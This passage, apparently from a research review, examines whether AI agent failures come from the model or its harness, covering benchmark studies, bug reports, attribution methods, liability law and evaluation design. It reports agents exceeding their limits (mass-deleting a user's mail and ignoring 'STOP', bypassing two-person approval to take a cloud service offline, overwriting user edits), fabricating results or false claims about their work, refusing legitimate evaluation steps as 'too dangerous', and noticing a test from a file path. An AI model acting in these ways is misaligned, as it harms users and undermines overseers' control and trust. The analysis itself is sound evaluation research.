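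$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the result for model $m$ in harness $h$, and a dot marks an average over all the models or all the harnesses. GPT in Pi also has a residual of +6, and the other two pairings have −6. The four residuals in a two-by-two table always have the same size, so they can't show whether Claude does unusually well in OpenHands or unusually badly in Pi.

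Each model had only one scored run per task in each harness, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck. But Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands, while GPT solved seven more, and chance is unlikely to explain a shift that large.

### One model in four harnesses

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a crossed study of four harnesses, four core models and six benchmarks. The harnesses were Codex, Pi, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and LangChain's DeepAgents. They ran each configuration four times on each task. The study covers 52,168 runs, including those from two reference systems and a stress test.

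Besides task success, they measured the *Valid Completion Rate* (VCR), the share of runs that end normally and leave a result that the scoring program can use:

$$VCR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i V_i$$

$N_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended normally, $V_i$ is 1 if it left a usable result, and $n$ is the number of runs. A crash, a timeout or an empty submission lowers the rate, but a wrong answer does not.

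The next table covers 45 coding problems that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. In each cell, the first figure is the share of runs that solved the problem and the second is the VCR.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1% / 99.4% | 32.2% / 99.4% | 35.6% / 94.4% | 36.1% / 99.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% / 47.8% | 62.8% / 95.0% | 52.2% / 87.2% | 30.6% / 70.6% |
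| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% / 25.6% | 48.9% / 95.0% | 42.2% / 96.1% | 10.6% / 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0% / 80.6% | 22.2% / 88.9% | 25.0% / 92.2% | 26.7% / 98.3% |

DeepSeek solved about the same number of problems in each harness, while Kimi solved more than four times as many in OpenCode as in Codex. The harness also changed how models ranked: DeepSeek beat MiniMax in Codex, but MiniMax solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek in OpenCode.

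Other benchmarks produced even wider gaps. On LOCA-Bench, which tests long jobs with many tools, MiniMax solved 12.7% of tasks in Pi and 87.0% in Codex. On ClawMark, a simulation of office work over several days, Kimi scored 11.9 out of 100 in Pi and 70.4 in OpenCode. But on VitaBench, a set of customer-service tasks, MiniMax scored between 45.1% and 51.0% in all four harnesses. Zhang and colleagues switched off the harnesses' own tools for that benchmark, which gave the harnesses less influence on the results.

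The two largest residuals for valid completion on the coding problems both involve Kimi. The averages predict that Kimi in Pi would complete about 74.7% of its runs validly, but it completed 96.1%, a residual of +21.4 points. In DeepAgents, its residual was −20.0 points. A good match can also have a negative residual. DeepSeek in OpenCode has a residual of −11.5 points even though 99.4% of its runs were valid, because the averages predict an impossible 111%.

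The residual for a model-harness pairing also varies with the kind of work. When Zhang and colleagues compared the three models that could be run on all six benchmarks, Kimi in Codex had a residual of −17.6 points on the coding problems and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. Its average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, which would hide both differences from anyone who looked only at the average.

For LOCA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also divided the variation in average success among its sources. The harness accounted for 67.2%, the model for 9.4% and the pairing of the two for 23.4%. The same calculation on the coding results above gives about a third to each source. These are shares of the variation among the averages of whole configurations, so they aren't comparable with Gringras's 0.5%, which was a share of the variation among individual answers.

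### Clean endings without a solution

An agent can have a high VCR and still fail most tasks. On LOCA-Bench, 97.3% of MiniMax's runs in OpenCode were valid, but only 21.0% solved the task. In Codex, its VCR was almost the same, at 98.0%, but its success rate was 87.0%. Crashes and timeouts therefore can't explain the gap in success rates between those two harnesses.

Kimi's results on ClawMark are a more extreme case. In Codex, every run ended cleanly, but the average score was 12.0. In DeepAgents, only 53.3% of runs were valid, yet the average score was 58.7, partly because ClawMark gives credit for work finished before an interruption. On the coding problems, 25 runs ended abnormally even though they had already fixed the bug.

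Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of Kimi's low scores. In 40.5% of its ClawMark runs in Pi, the model's reasoning included an intention to act, but the reply contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 6.75% of runs in Codex and never in the other two harnesses. Within Pi and within Codex, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so something else must have lowered the scores of the unaffected runs. Kimi used about 56,000 tokens per run in Pi and 3.2 million in OpenCode, so most of its runs in Pi apparently stopped after very little work.

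An empty reply after a stated plan could come from the model or from a parser that discarded the tool call, as vLLM's parser sometimes did with Kimi K2.

### Tool errors and recovery in Harness-Bench

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested more models and harnesses but ran each combination only once. The benchmark first appeared in May 2026, and its revised version has 300 tasks, such as updating business records or repairing software. Ten models worked in seven harnesses on 274 of the tasks, and seven of the models also did 26 tasks involving images, for a total of 20,454 runs. Each task has several parts, and its score is

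$$Q = g\sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is entirely right and $w_j$ is that part's weight. The factor $g$ is normally 1. It drops to 0, and takes the whole score with it, if the agent tampers with protected files, discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action.

On the 274 general tasks, the best and worst harnesses were only 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source agent. Yao and colleagues also tested choosing a separate harness for each model, using some tasks to make the choice and others to check it. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.5 to 2.7 points, but the average score hardly changed. For most of these models, the choice of harness mattered much less than Zhang and colleagues' extreme cases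 would suggest.

To study errors, Yao and colleagues had a language model label 5,600 runs of the general tasks. Two people independently labelled 100 runs from the study and matched the model's labels 97% and 98% of the time. The researchers chose the sample to include runs at every level of success, so the error counts aren't error rates for the whole benchmark.

Agents recovered fully after 655 of 729 tool errors, or 89.8%. They recovered after only 7 of 962 verification errors, such as declaring a job complete when a required document was missing. The categories themselves partly explain this difference. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, while nothing prompts an agent to check again after it wrongly treats a job as finished.

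One comparison shows how a tool's name can cause errors. Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times in 261 runs in Goose, and never in the same number of runs in OpenCode. All but one of those calls were to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose the model has to read text files through the shell. Other models in Goose switched to the shell when they needed to.

But these calls probably don't explain most of Qwen's 39-point loss. In the labelled sample, Qwen recovered from 40 of its 41 tool errors in Goose. Its runs there were also short, with a median of five requests to the model, compared with 15 in OpenCode. In one task about recovering certificate records, Qwen detected that it was using the wrong tool but repeated the call. It eventually read the right files but never wrote the recovery plan, and six required files were missing. The run scored zero, compared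 with 0.92 out of 1 for Qwen in OpenCode.

Compaction caused another fault. In 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in Nanobot, a lightweight agent, the harness replaced tool results with compaction notices before they reached the model. The model would request part of a file and receive a notice instead of the contents. In one software repair, it kept rereading small pieces of the code and didn't make its first change until request 46. The repair took 67 requests in total, compared with 12 in Codex. Nanobot had kept much of the model's old reasoning while discarding recent tool results, roughly the reverse of the Claude Code bug.

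### Longer instructions and broken formats

Instructions alone can have a similar effect. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) used "harness" to mean the text that tells a model how to work, and kept the rest of the software the same. The light version contained a role and the task. The balanced version added a four-step process and a list of permitted files, and the strict version had six stages with explicit success criteria.

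| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

Under the two heavier versions, these two models failed 26 times, 25 of them with format violations. According to Cho, the long instructions led the models to describe their work when they should have returned only a JSON object. Gemini's results fit this explanation, since it still completed every task in the two groups that mainly involved editing or repairing files.

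The evidence is thin because each percentage comes from 24 invented tasks, each run once, so a single task is worth 4.2 points. Qwen's apparent gain from light to strict is one extra task. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 58.3% runs from 36.6% to 78.2%.

Cho also concludes that the models understood the tasks, because none of the 26 failures was labelled a wrong answer. This doesn't follow, because the classifier used that label only for output it could parse. A wrong answer surrounded by explanation would count as a format violation. More lenient scoring would show how many answers were right.

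### Failed tasks and harmful actions

Almost all of this evidence concerns unfinished or incorrect work. Harness-Bench does penalise prohibited actions, but it gives a zero both to an agent that leaks sensitive data and to one that produces nothing, so its average scores don't distinguish between the two.

*AM-Bench* (2026), which crosses five models with four harnesses, comes closer to measuring safety because it records whether agents broke a constraint as well as whether they finished the task. Agents broke constraints in 1.3% of runs with complete instructions and in 53.3% of runs where the constraint was ambiguous. In most of the ambiguous runs where they broke the constraint, they still completed the task, so a benchmark that scored only completion would have counted those runs as successes. But breaking a constraint is not always harmful, and these figures combine all the harnesses.

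### Which parts of a harness matter?

Comparing whole harnesses can't show which part caused a difference in results, because two products may differ in prompts, tools, compaction and stopping rules at once. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built one harness with a fixed loop and varied three of its parts. They tested four models on two benchmarks, in 176 settings altogether.

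Context management, including compaction, helped most with small context windows, mainly because it stopped runs from ending when the window overflowed. One version let the model retrieve text that the harness had removed, but models rarely did so and their accuracy didn't improve. Keeping a written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks, but for stronger models it mostly saved money by cutting redundant checks. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that wrote them well could work with a shell alone at much lower cost.

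*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that adding a limited number of automatic retries to a coding harness did not significantly change task success under any of the conditions tested. The agent recovered without them in all 102 runs that had a temporary fault in the sandbox.

Changes made for one model and one task can have much larger effects. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to rewrite harnesses for small models, and performance improved significantly in 16 of 21 task-model combinations. On a budget-approval task, a small Gemma model's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% that the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in a generic harness. The new harness supplied a fixed plan, offered fewer tools and blocked the agent from sending the same message twice. Because these changes were made at the same time, the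 result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why the best harness for one model may not suit another

A harness feature helps only if the model makes the mistake the feature corrects. Li and colleagues read matching runs to see why the rankings changed. The Pi harness sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT did well in Pi because it set its own time limits on most of its commands. A model that doesn't set them would do better in a harness that does.

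Kimi K3 often sent edit requests without the new text. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, so it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs, and nearly all of them scored zero. Kimi did best on all three benchmarks in an agent that Li and colleagues built from the openJiuwen framework. When a reply hits its length limit, that agent prompts the model to continue, whereas Pi ends the run. Across all the models, the agent resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit.

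The best harness also depends on the task, and for four of the five models it changed from one benchmark to another. Models did not always do best in their developer's own harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on the third, and GPT did not do best in Codex on any of them.

Harness rankings partly carry over between models. When Zhang and colleagues chose a harness for each of three models using only the other two models' results, they picked OpenCode every time. It was the best choice for MiniMax and Kimi and a close second for Qwen. The harness can also have only a small effect on success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness shifted the success rates of two recent models by at most 8 points, although it changed their token costs by a factor of up to 40.

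A harness's average therefore depends on which models the researchers tested. If most of those models fail to set time limits, a harness that sets them will rank highly, but its rank is weak evidence of how well it will work with a model that already sets its own.

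## Deciding whether the model or the harness is at fault

When a failure depends on the pairing of model and harness, blaming either one alone is misleading. The incidents described so far are easier to compare by where the fault arose. In some, the model received the wrong input, or the software prevented it from producing the right output. In others, the model proposed a sound action and the software carried it out incorrectly. Sometimes the model had a faulty tendency that one harness exposed and another hid.

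| Case | Where the fault entered | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's lost tool calls on vLLM | Mostly the model's input | Strong: valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 after the repairs |
| Claude Code's missing reasoning | The model's input | Strong: Anthropic traced the bug to one change and fixed it |
| Yue's deleted email | Perhaps the model's input | Weak: no public record of what the model read |
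| Agents that stopped searching | Right output unreachable | Strong: tool calls vanished with the JSON schema and returned without it |
| Anthropic's faulty token selector | Right output unreachable | Strong for Haiku 3.5, weaker for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Reversed scrolling in the Gemini harness | Right proposal, wrong action | Strong: all six tests failed before the correction and passed after it |
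| Runaway deletion in Cursor | Flawed proposal, far worse action | Weak: one user's plausible diagnosis |
| Kimi K2's calls to missing tools | Model tendency, hidden on Moonshot's service | Fairly strong: similar rates on six other services |
| Invented fields in Pi | Model tendency, exposed by a strict harness | Good that it exists, weak on where it came from |

In most of the strong cases, someone changed one part of the system and ran it again. The two weakest cases rely on a single run that nobody has repeated.

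### Replacing one part at a time

The best way to test a suspected cause is to replace only that component and see whether the failure goes away. To find out whether compaction led Yue's agent to delete her mail, an investigator would need a copy of the inbox and the exact text the model received just before the first deletion. They would run the model from that point many times, then many more times with her instruction to wait restored. If the agent deleted mail in 60% of the first set of runs and 2% of the second, the missing instruction was a cause. The instruction made no difference if the rate was 60% in both sets.

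*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for tests of this kind. The software can resample one of the agent's decisions, force a particular decision, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation history, or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. Restoring Yue's instruction would be an edit to the history. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, because rerunning an agent with real ones could send the same email again.

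*AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support agent for supercomputer users, explains why an investigator also needs reruns in which nothing has changed. Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time at random. An engineer collects 100 failed runs, adds a useless line to the prompt and runs the task another 100 times. About 70 of the new runs succeed, but about 70 would also have succeeded without the line. The line seems to help only because the engineer is comparing the new runs with runs selected because they failed. The right comparison is with another 100 runs of the unchanged prompt.

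Rerunning from an early step creates a different problem, because it also resamples every later step. Suppose an agent lists the mail at step 1, decides to delete it at step 5 and sends the command at step 6. Restarting from step 1 will sometimes prevent the deletion even if listing the mail had nothing to do with it, because step 5 may turn out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome, which here is step 5.

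Having a language model read the log and name the step at fault would take much less work, but Shah puts the best accuracy on a benchmark for that task at only about 14%. The task is hard partly because the step that does the damage often just carries out an earlier decision.

Replacing the harness can also swap one kind of failure for another. In one test in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model in a harness called ZCode failed mainly by acting too early, at a rate of 0.66. In Inspect, that rate fell to 0.29, but the model now failed to act at all at a rate of 0.37, so the total failure rate hardly changed. Comparing only the totals would miss a large difference in safety, because an agent that fails to act seldom deletes anything.

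### How much is due to the harness?

The test becomes harder to interpret when the model and the harness both matter. Suppose that an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and that its developers can improve the model, the harness or both:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 12% |
| New model | 15% | 2% |

Together, the new model and the new harness cut failures from 20% to 2%, but the share credited to each depends on which the developers install first. If they install the model first, failures fall from 20% to 15%, so the model seems to account for 5 of the 18 percentage points and the harness for the other 13. If they install the harness first, failures fall from 20% to 12%, so the harness seems to account for 8 points and the model for 10.

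The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each contribution over every possible order:

$$\text{model: } \frac{5 + 10}{2} = 7.5 \qquad\qquad \text{harness: } \frac{8 + 13}{2} = 10.5$$

These shares add up to the full 18 points, but the two improvements on their own are worth only 5 and 8. The remaining 5 points appear only when the developers make both changes, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each change. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the data don't determine it.

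So the question of how much is due to the harness has no single answer, though narrower questions do. A company that can't change its model will gain 8 points from the new harness, while one that has already switched to the new model will gain 13. These figures also depend on the particular replacement model and harness. A better new harness would raise the harness's share, even though the old harness hadn't changed.

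The shares are also less certain than the failure rates used to calculate them. With 100 independent runs of each configuration, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 7.5-point share would run from about 1 to 14 points. The intervals for the two shares would overlap too much to tell which improvement mattered more.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a failure requires two faults. Suppose an agent deletes mail without approval only if compaction drops the user's rule and the model also fails to ask. Repairing either fault prevents the failure, so each seems to be 100% responsible. But once developers have repaired one, repairing the other has no further effect, so each could also seem irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each fault. Shah tested this on an artificial example with a known answer, in which two steps shared a total effect of 0.91, and the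 software assigned them 0.44 and 0.45.

Changes to an agent often interact. *DAAF* (2026), a study of repairs to agent systems, found that replacing one part had an effect in 11.36% of cases when it was the only change, but in 31.02% when combined with other changes. Testing one part at a time would therefore miss many effects. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) first measures the total loss that infrastructure faults cause a financial agent, then uses the Shapley value only to divide that loss among individual messages.

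### 255 bugs that needed both a model and a harness

Bug reports show what such failures look like in ordinary use. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., July 2026) studies four open-source projects: Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI (a framework for building teams of agents). It defines an *agent-reactive bug* as one that appears only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles that behaviour badly.

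They began with 32,373 reports and narrowed them to 3,037 bugs that could involve a model and had attracted enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these and found 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4%. They then sorted the bugs by what the model had done and by how the project's developers responded:

| What triggered the bug | Bugs | Developers changed the harness | Developers blamed the model |
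|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| It gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Its message didn't fit the expected template | 49 | 18 | 5 |
| It took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| It made a false statement about its work or surroundings | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| It returned an empty response | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| The context overflowed | 11 | 2 | 1 |
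| It named a tool or argument that didn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 62 | 39 |

The most common result was a *silent error*, in which the agent seemed to work normally but the outcome was wrong. There were 108 silent errors, 71 crashes, 34 visible error messages, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs. In one Codex report, compaction removed the record of files the agent had already edited, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent described a series of checks in the browser's developer tools, but the harness had no record of any such tool calls. Silent errors are probably undercounted, because users can report only what they notice.

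The harness often determined what effect a model's mistake had. When a model gave a tool an unexpected argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI usually returned the error to the model, which led to a retry loop in 13 of 29 cases. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases. Sometimes the model had made no mistake. In one Gemini CLI report, the model wrote a valid description of a code change that contained backticks. The harness passed the text through the shell, which treated the part between the backticks as a command and removed it from the description.

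Users mostly wanted changes to the harness. In 168 of the 255 reports, they submitted new code for it or complained about it, and they complained about the model alone in only seven. Developers blamed the model in 39 reports, but most often, in 116, they responded without committing to where the problem should be fixed. In 19 reports, users pointed to the harness while developers explicitly blamed the model, and ten of these were about ignored instructions.

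One such dispute began when Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before applying the model's edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

These figures are poor evidence of where the faults were. Outside users can write code for an open-source harness but can't retrain the model, so they would favour harness repairs whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues also included LangChain and CrewAI reports only if someone had linked a proposed code change, which raises the share of users who seem to want a code change. Since each bug depended on both the model's behaviour and the harness's response, a counterfactual test could reasonably identify either as the cause.

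### Cause, repair and responsibility

People in these reports disagree partly because they are answering different questions: what caused the failure, where it is best fixed, and who is responsible for it. The answers can differ. In the Codex dispute, the cause may have been a model that disregarded the user's edits, but a harness that refused to overwrite a changed file would protect the user whichever model was running. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness, so it is responsible either way.

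Conversely, better training could reduce the damage from a harness fault. If a terminal tool returns the success code for commands that never ran, the harness is at fault, but a model that looks in the folder afterwards would catch the error. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the related point that locating the origin of a failure does not establish whether a proposed change would fix it.

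Published lists of failure types can blur these questions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sorts failures by remedy, such as repairing the harness, changing an agent's role or supplying missing knowledge. This suits an engineer who can't retrain the model. But the harness category contains failures that a harness repair would fix, and the model may have caused some of them.

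*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao et al., 2026) uses a language model to diagnose failed runs. The diagnosis is either one of five harness causes, such as an ambiguous prompt or a faulty tool description, or a single label for everything that seems to be the fault of the agent's model. The system accepts a harness repair only if it reduces the targeted failure without making other behaviour worse, which is a useful check on the diagnosis. But the system then trains the agent's model on successful runs from the repaired harness. The harness's improvements are then partly in the weights, so a later comparison can't cleanly separate the model's effect from the harness's. The same difficulty arises with the fields Claude invents in Pi, if it learned that habit in a more forgiving harness.

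*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lists nine categories of cause, including the agent, its authority, its environment and the program that scores it, and lets a reviewer name a primary cause and contributing ones. If a travel agent proposes a purchase above its spending limit and a correct safeguard blocks it, the main fault lies with the agent and its use of authority. If a booking breaks a wheelchair-access rule that nobody gave the system, the fault may instead lie in the system's description of the world. If two databases disagree about whether a parcel arrived, the reviewer can leave the cause open.

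### Does a harness fault excuse the model?

A model can act only on the text it receives. If compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, the model could not have known that she gave it. One could argue that a fault in the harness therefore excuses the model for whatever follows from it. This argument is convincing when the fault leaves the model no better option, as when the model correctly asks to scroll down and the harness scrolls up.

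Many harness faults still leave the model a better option. Deleting hundreds of emails is drastic even if the conversation contains no rule against it, so a careful model would show the user a list and ask first. The agents that lost their search tools because of a JSON schema provide some evidence for this. None of them searched, but one model left fields empty while another made up results, and the schema doesn't explain that difference.

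Asking also has drawbacks. An agent that asks before every step saves its user little time, and it is hard to cut only the unnecessary questions. *AskALCF* reports that after a prompt change meant to do this, its agent also began to leave out necessary questions. A model may not know that an action is irreversible, and a user may not catch the mistake. The Cursor agent meant to delete one temporary folder, which a user would probably have approved.

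Under the definition used earlier, a model's response to damaged input doesn't count as its own behaviour. But harnesses damage inputs often enough that how cautiously a model acts in those conditions is worth measuring separately. A model can't pay compensation or repair itself, so "the model is at fault" is best read as a claim about what its developer should change.

### When a bug hides a disposition

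An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and stop looking after finding a bug. Suppose OpenClaw's records proved that compaction had dropped Yue's rule. The developers could fix compaction and correctly announce that a bug caused the incident, but still leave in place a model that deletes mail without asking whenever a user forgets to forbid it.

Repairing the software around Kimi K2 recovered most of the missing tool calls, but the model still tried to call tools it didn't have. An engineer could easily have stopped investigating after finding the first bug and missed this tendency.

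The most direct way to tell a bug from a disposition is to fix the bug and rerun the job, since a failure that persists needs another explanation. An investigator can also move the model to a different harness, where a failure caused by a disposition should recur but one caused by a bug in the old harness should not. Other models can also be run in the faulty harness. If they all fail in the same way, the fault is probably enough to explain the failure. If only some do, as with the invented search results, the model contributes too.

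The bug must also be able to cause the behaviour being investigated. Losing the instruction to wait could explain why Yue's agent started deleting. It couldn't explain why the agent carried on after she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", if that message reached the model. The raw text of each action the model proposed would help here, along with the exact input that preceded it, because a log of executed actions can't show whether the model proposed them.

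A few clean reruns are not enough to rule out a rare disposition. If an agent completes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence, because

$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

At 10,000 jobs a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 300 failures a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

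### Who controls what

Responsibility depends on what each party could have foreseen and prevented. Agents usually involve five parties, though one company may fill several roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude and Claude Code.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, recommended settings, and the chat template of an open model | Invented search results |
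| Hosting provider | Sampler, format enforcement and often the tool-call parser | Kimi K2's lost tool calls |
| Harness maker | Context, tools, retries, stopping rules and approval gates | Stop messages that didn't stop OpenClaw |
| Deployer | Permissions, connected accounts and the choice of model and harness | Access to a live system that the job didn't require |
| User | The request, backups and supervision | Giving an agent a real inbox after testing it only on a small one |

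The deployer's part in a failure is easy to overlook. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A more cautious model might have stopped, but narrower permissions would have prevented the change whatever the model did.

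Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent, not just on the model. This limits how much blame users deserve. Yue admitted making a rookie mistake, but the harness also failed to treat any of her messages as a command to stop.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make some of these distinctions matter in court. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so someone whose files an agent destroyed might be able to claim against both the harness company and the model developer. A component maker can escape liability by proving that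 the defect came from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. A model developer that blames the harness would probably rely on this defence. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the directive's preamble, claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that difficulty. The directive covers lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so it could cover family photos but not a company's customer records. It also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, which may protect the makers of some harnesses. Each member state must write these rules into its own law by December 9, 2026, but less than four months before that deadline only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according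 to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

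## Designing evaluations that separate the model from its harness

Much of the evidence needed to assign fault has to be collected before anything goes wrong, and evaluators are well placed to do this. They first have to decide what they are testing, because that determines which harness they need.

| Target | Question | Suitable harness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dispositions | What do the weights make likely when the input is correct? | Several simple harnesses, all checked for faults |
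| The product as deployed | What will happen to the people who use it? | The exact harness that users get, faults included |
| The best performance obtainable | What could the model do in skilled hands? | Whichever harness gets the most out of this model |

A result for one evaluation target doesn't answer questions about the others. Suppose a harness asks the user to approve every deletion, and few harmful deletions happen as a result. That is a real safety benefit of the product, but the low count can't establish the model's dispositions, because it could hide a model that constantly proposes to delete the wrong files.

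Official guidance makes part of this distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI bodies from ten governments, recommends scoring every model in the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the goal is to find out what each can do. Evaluators who tune prompts should do so on one set of tasks and report results on another, because otherwise the score will partly reflect how well the prompts happen to fit the tuning tasks. The guidance formally excludes agents and tests of what models tend to do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft that does cover agent systems in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026).

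### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Princeton team that runs its leaderboard ran every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent, to make the scores comparable. The researcher Nicholas Carlini later told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, confirmed the result and compared three other models. The Claude Code figures below match the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*.

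| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beat its successor by 9 points in CORE-Agent but lost to it by 36 in Claude Code. Kapoor doesn't know why. The newer models may suit Claude Code better, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

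Carlini also found grading errors. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid readings of them. After the team regraded eight tasks and removed one that nobody could reproduce any longer, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%.

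The score rose by 53 points with no change to the weights. Changes to the harness added 36 points, and corrections to the grading added 17. The 95% score is comparable with the others in the table only if those runs are regraded in the same way. The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

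### Record what the model read, what it wrote and what the software did

The first step is to save the exact tokens the model received, its raw proposal and the executed action in every round. A list of messages and executed actions is not enough, because the chat template or the parser may have changed the text in between, as happened with Kimi K2. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal the exact tokens, so an outside evaluator may only be able to save everything sent and returned. A fault in the company's software will then be hard to distinguish from the model's behaviour.

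Evaluators should also save the environment's final state. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but evaluators can only confirm that the reservation exists by checking the database.

Reconstructing the input afterwards is difficult. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions come from a mix of the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider. Small details can matter. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out malicious requests, error messages exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

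Someone then has to read the logs. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK and US government AI institutes, ran agents ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges, and the agents scored unexpectedly low. The transcripts showed that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scores alone would have suggested that they lacked the skill. A keyword search found only a few of these refusals because the models phrased them in many different ways.

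Logs can also show that the test is at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, where agents act as customer service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. Removing the flawed tasks raised the rate at which agents succeeded on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. These figures imply that agents passed all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the removed tasks, as one would expect if the tasks were broken. But the researchers had searched for flaws among the tasks that agents nearly always failed, so some increase was inevitable. Their manual check of each task is therefore better evidence than the higher score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

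### Check the equipment before testing the model

The next step is to compare the serving stack with a reference, because a fault there affects every later result. The International Network warns in its guidance that compressed weights, bugs in the serving program and wrong chat templates can all degrade a model in ways that average scores don't reveal. It recommends first trying an exploratory set of about two to five tasks and investigating any large difference from the developer's published scores. A set that size is enough to notice that no tool calls are getting through, but far too small to detect a 10-point loss. A check like Moonshot's, which compares thousands of responses with those of a reference service, is much more sensitive. Scripted actions like those of Aggarwal and colleagues can test the harness without any model.

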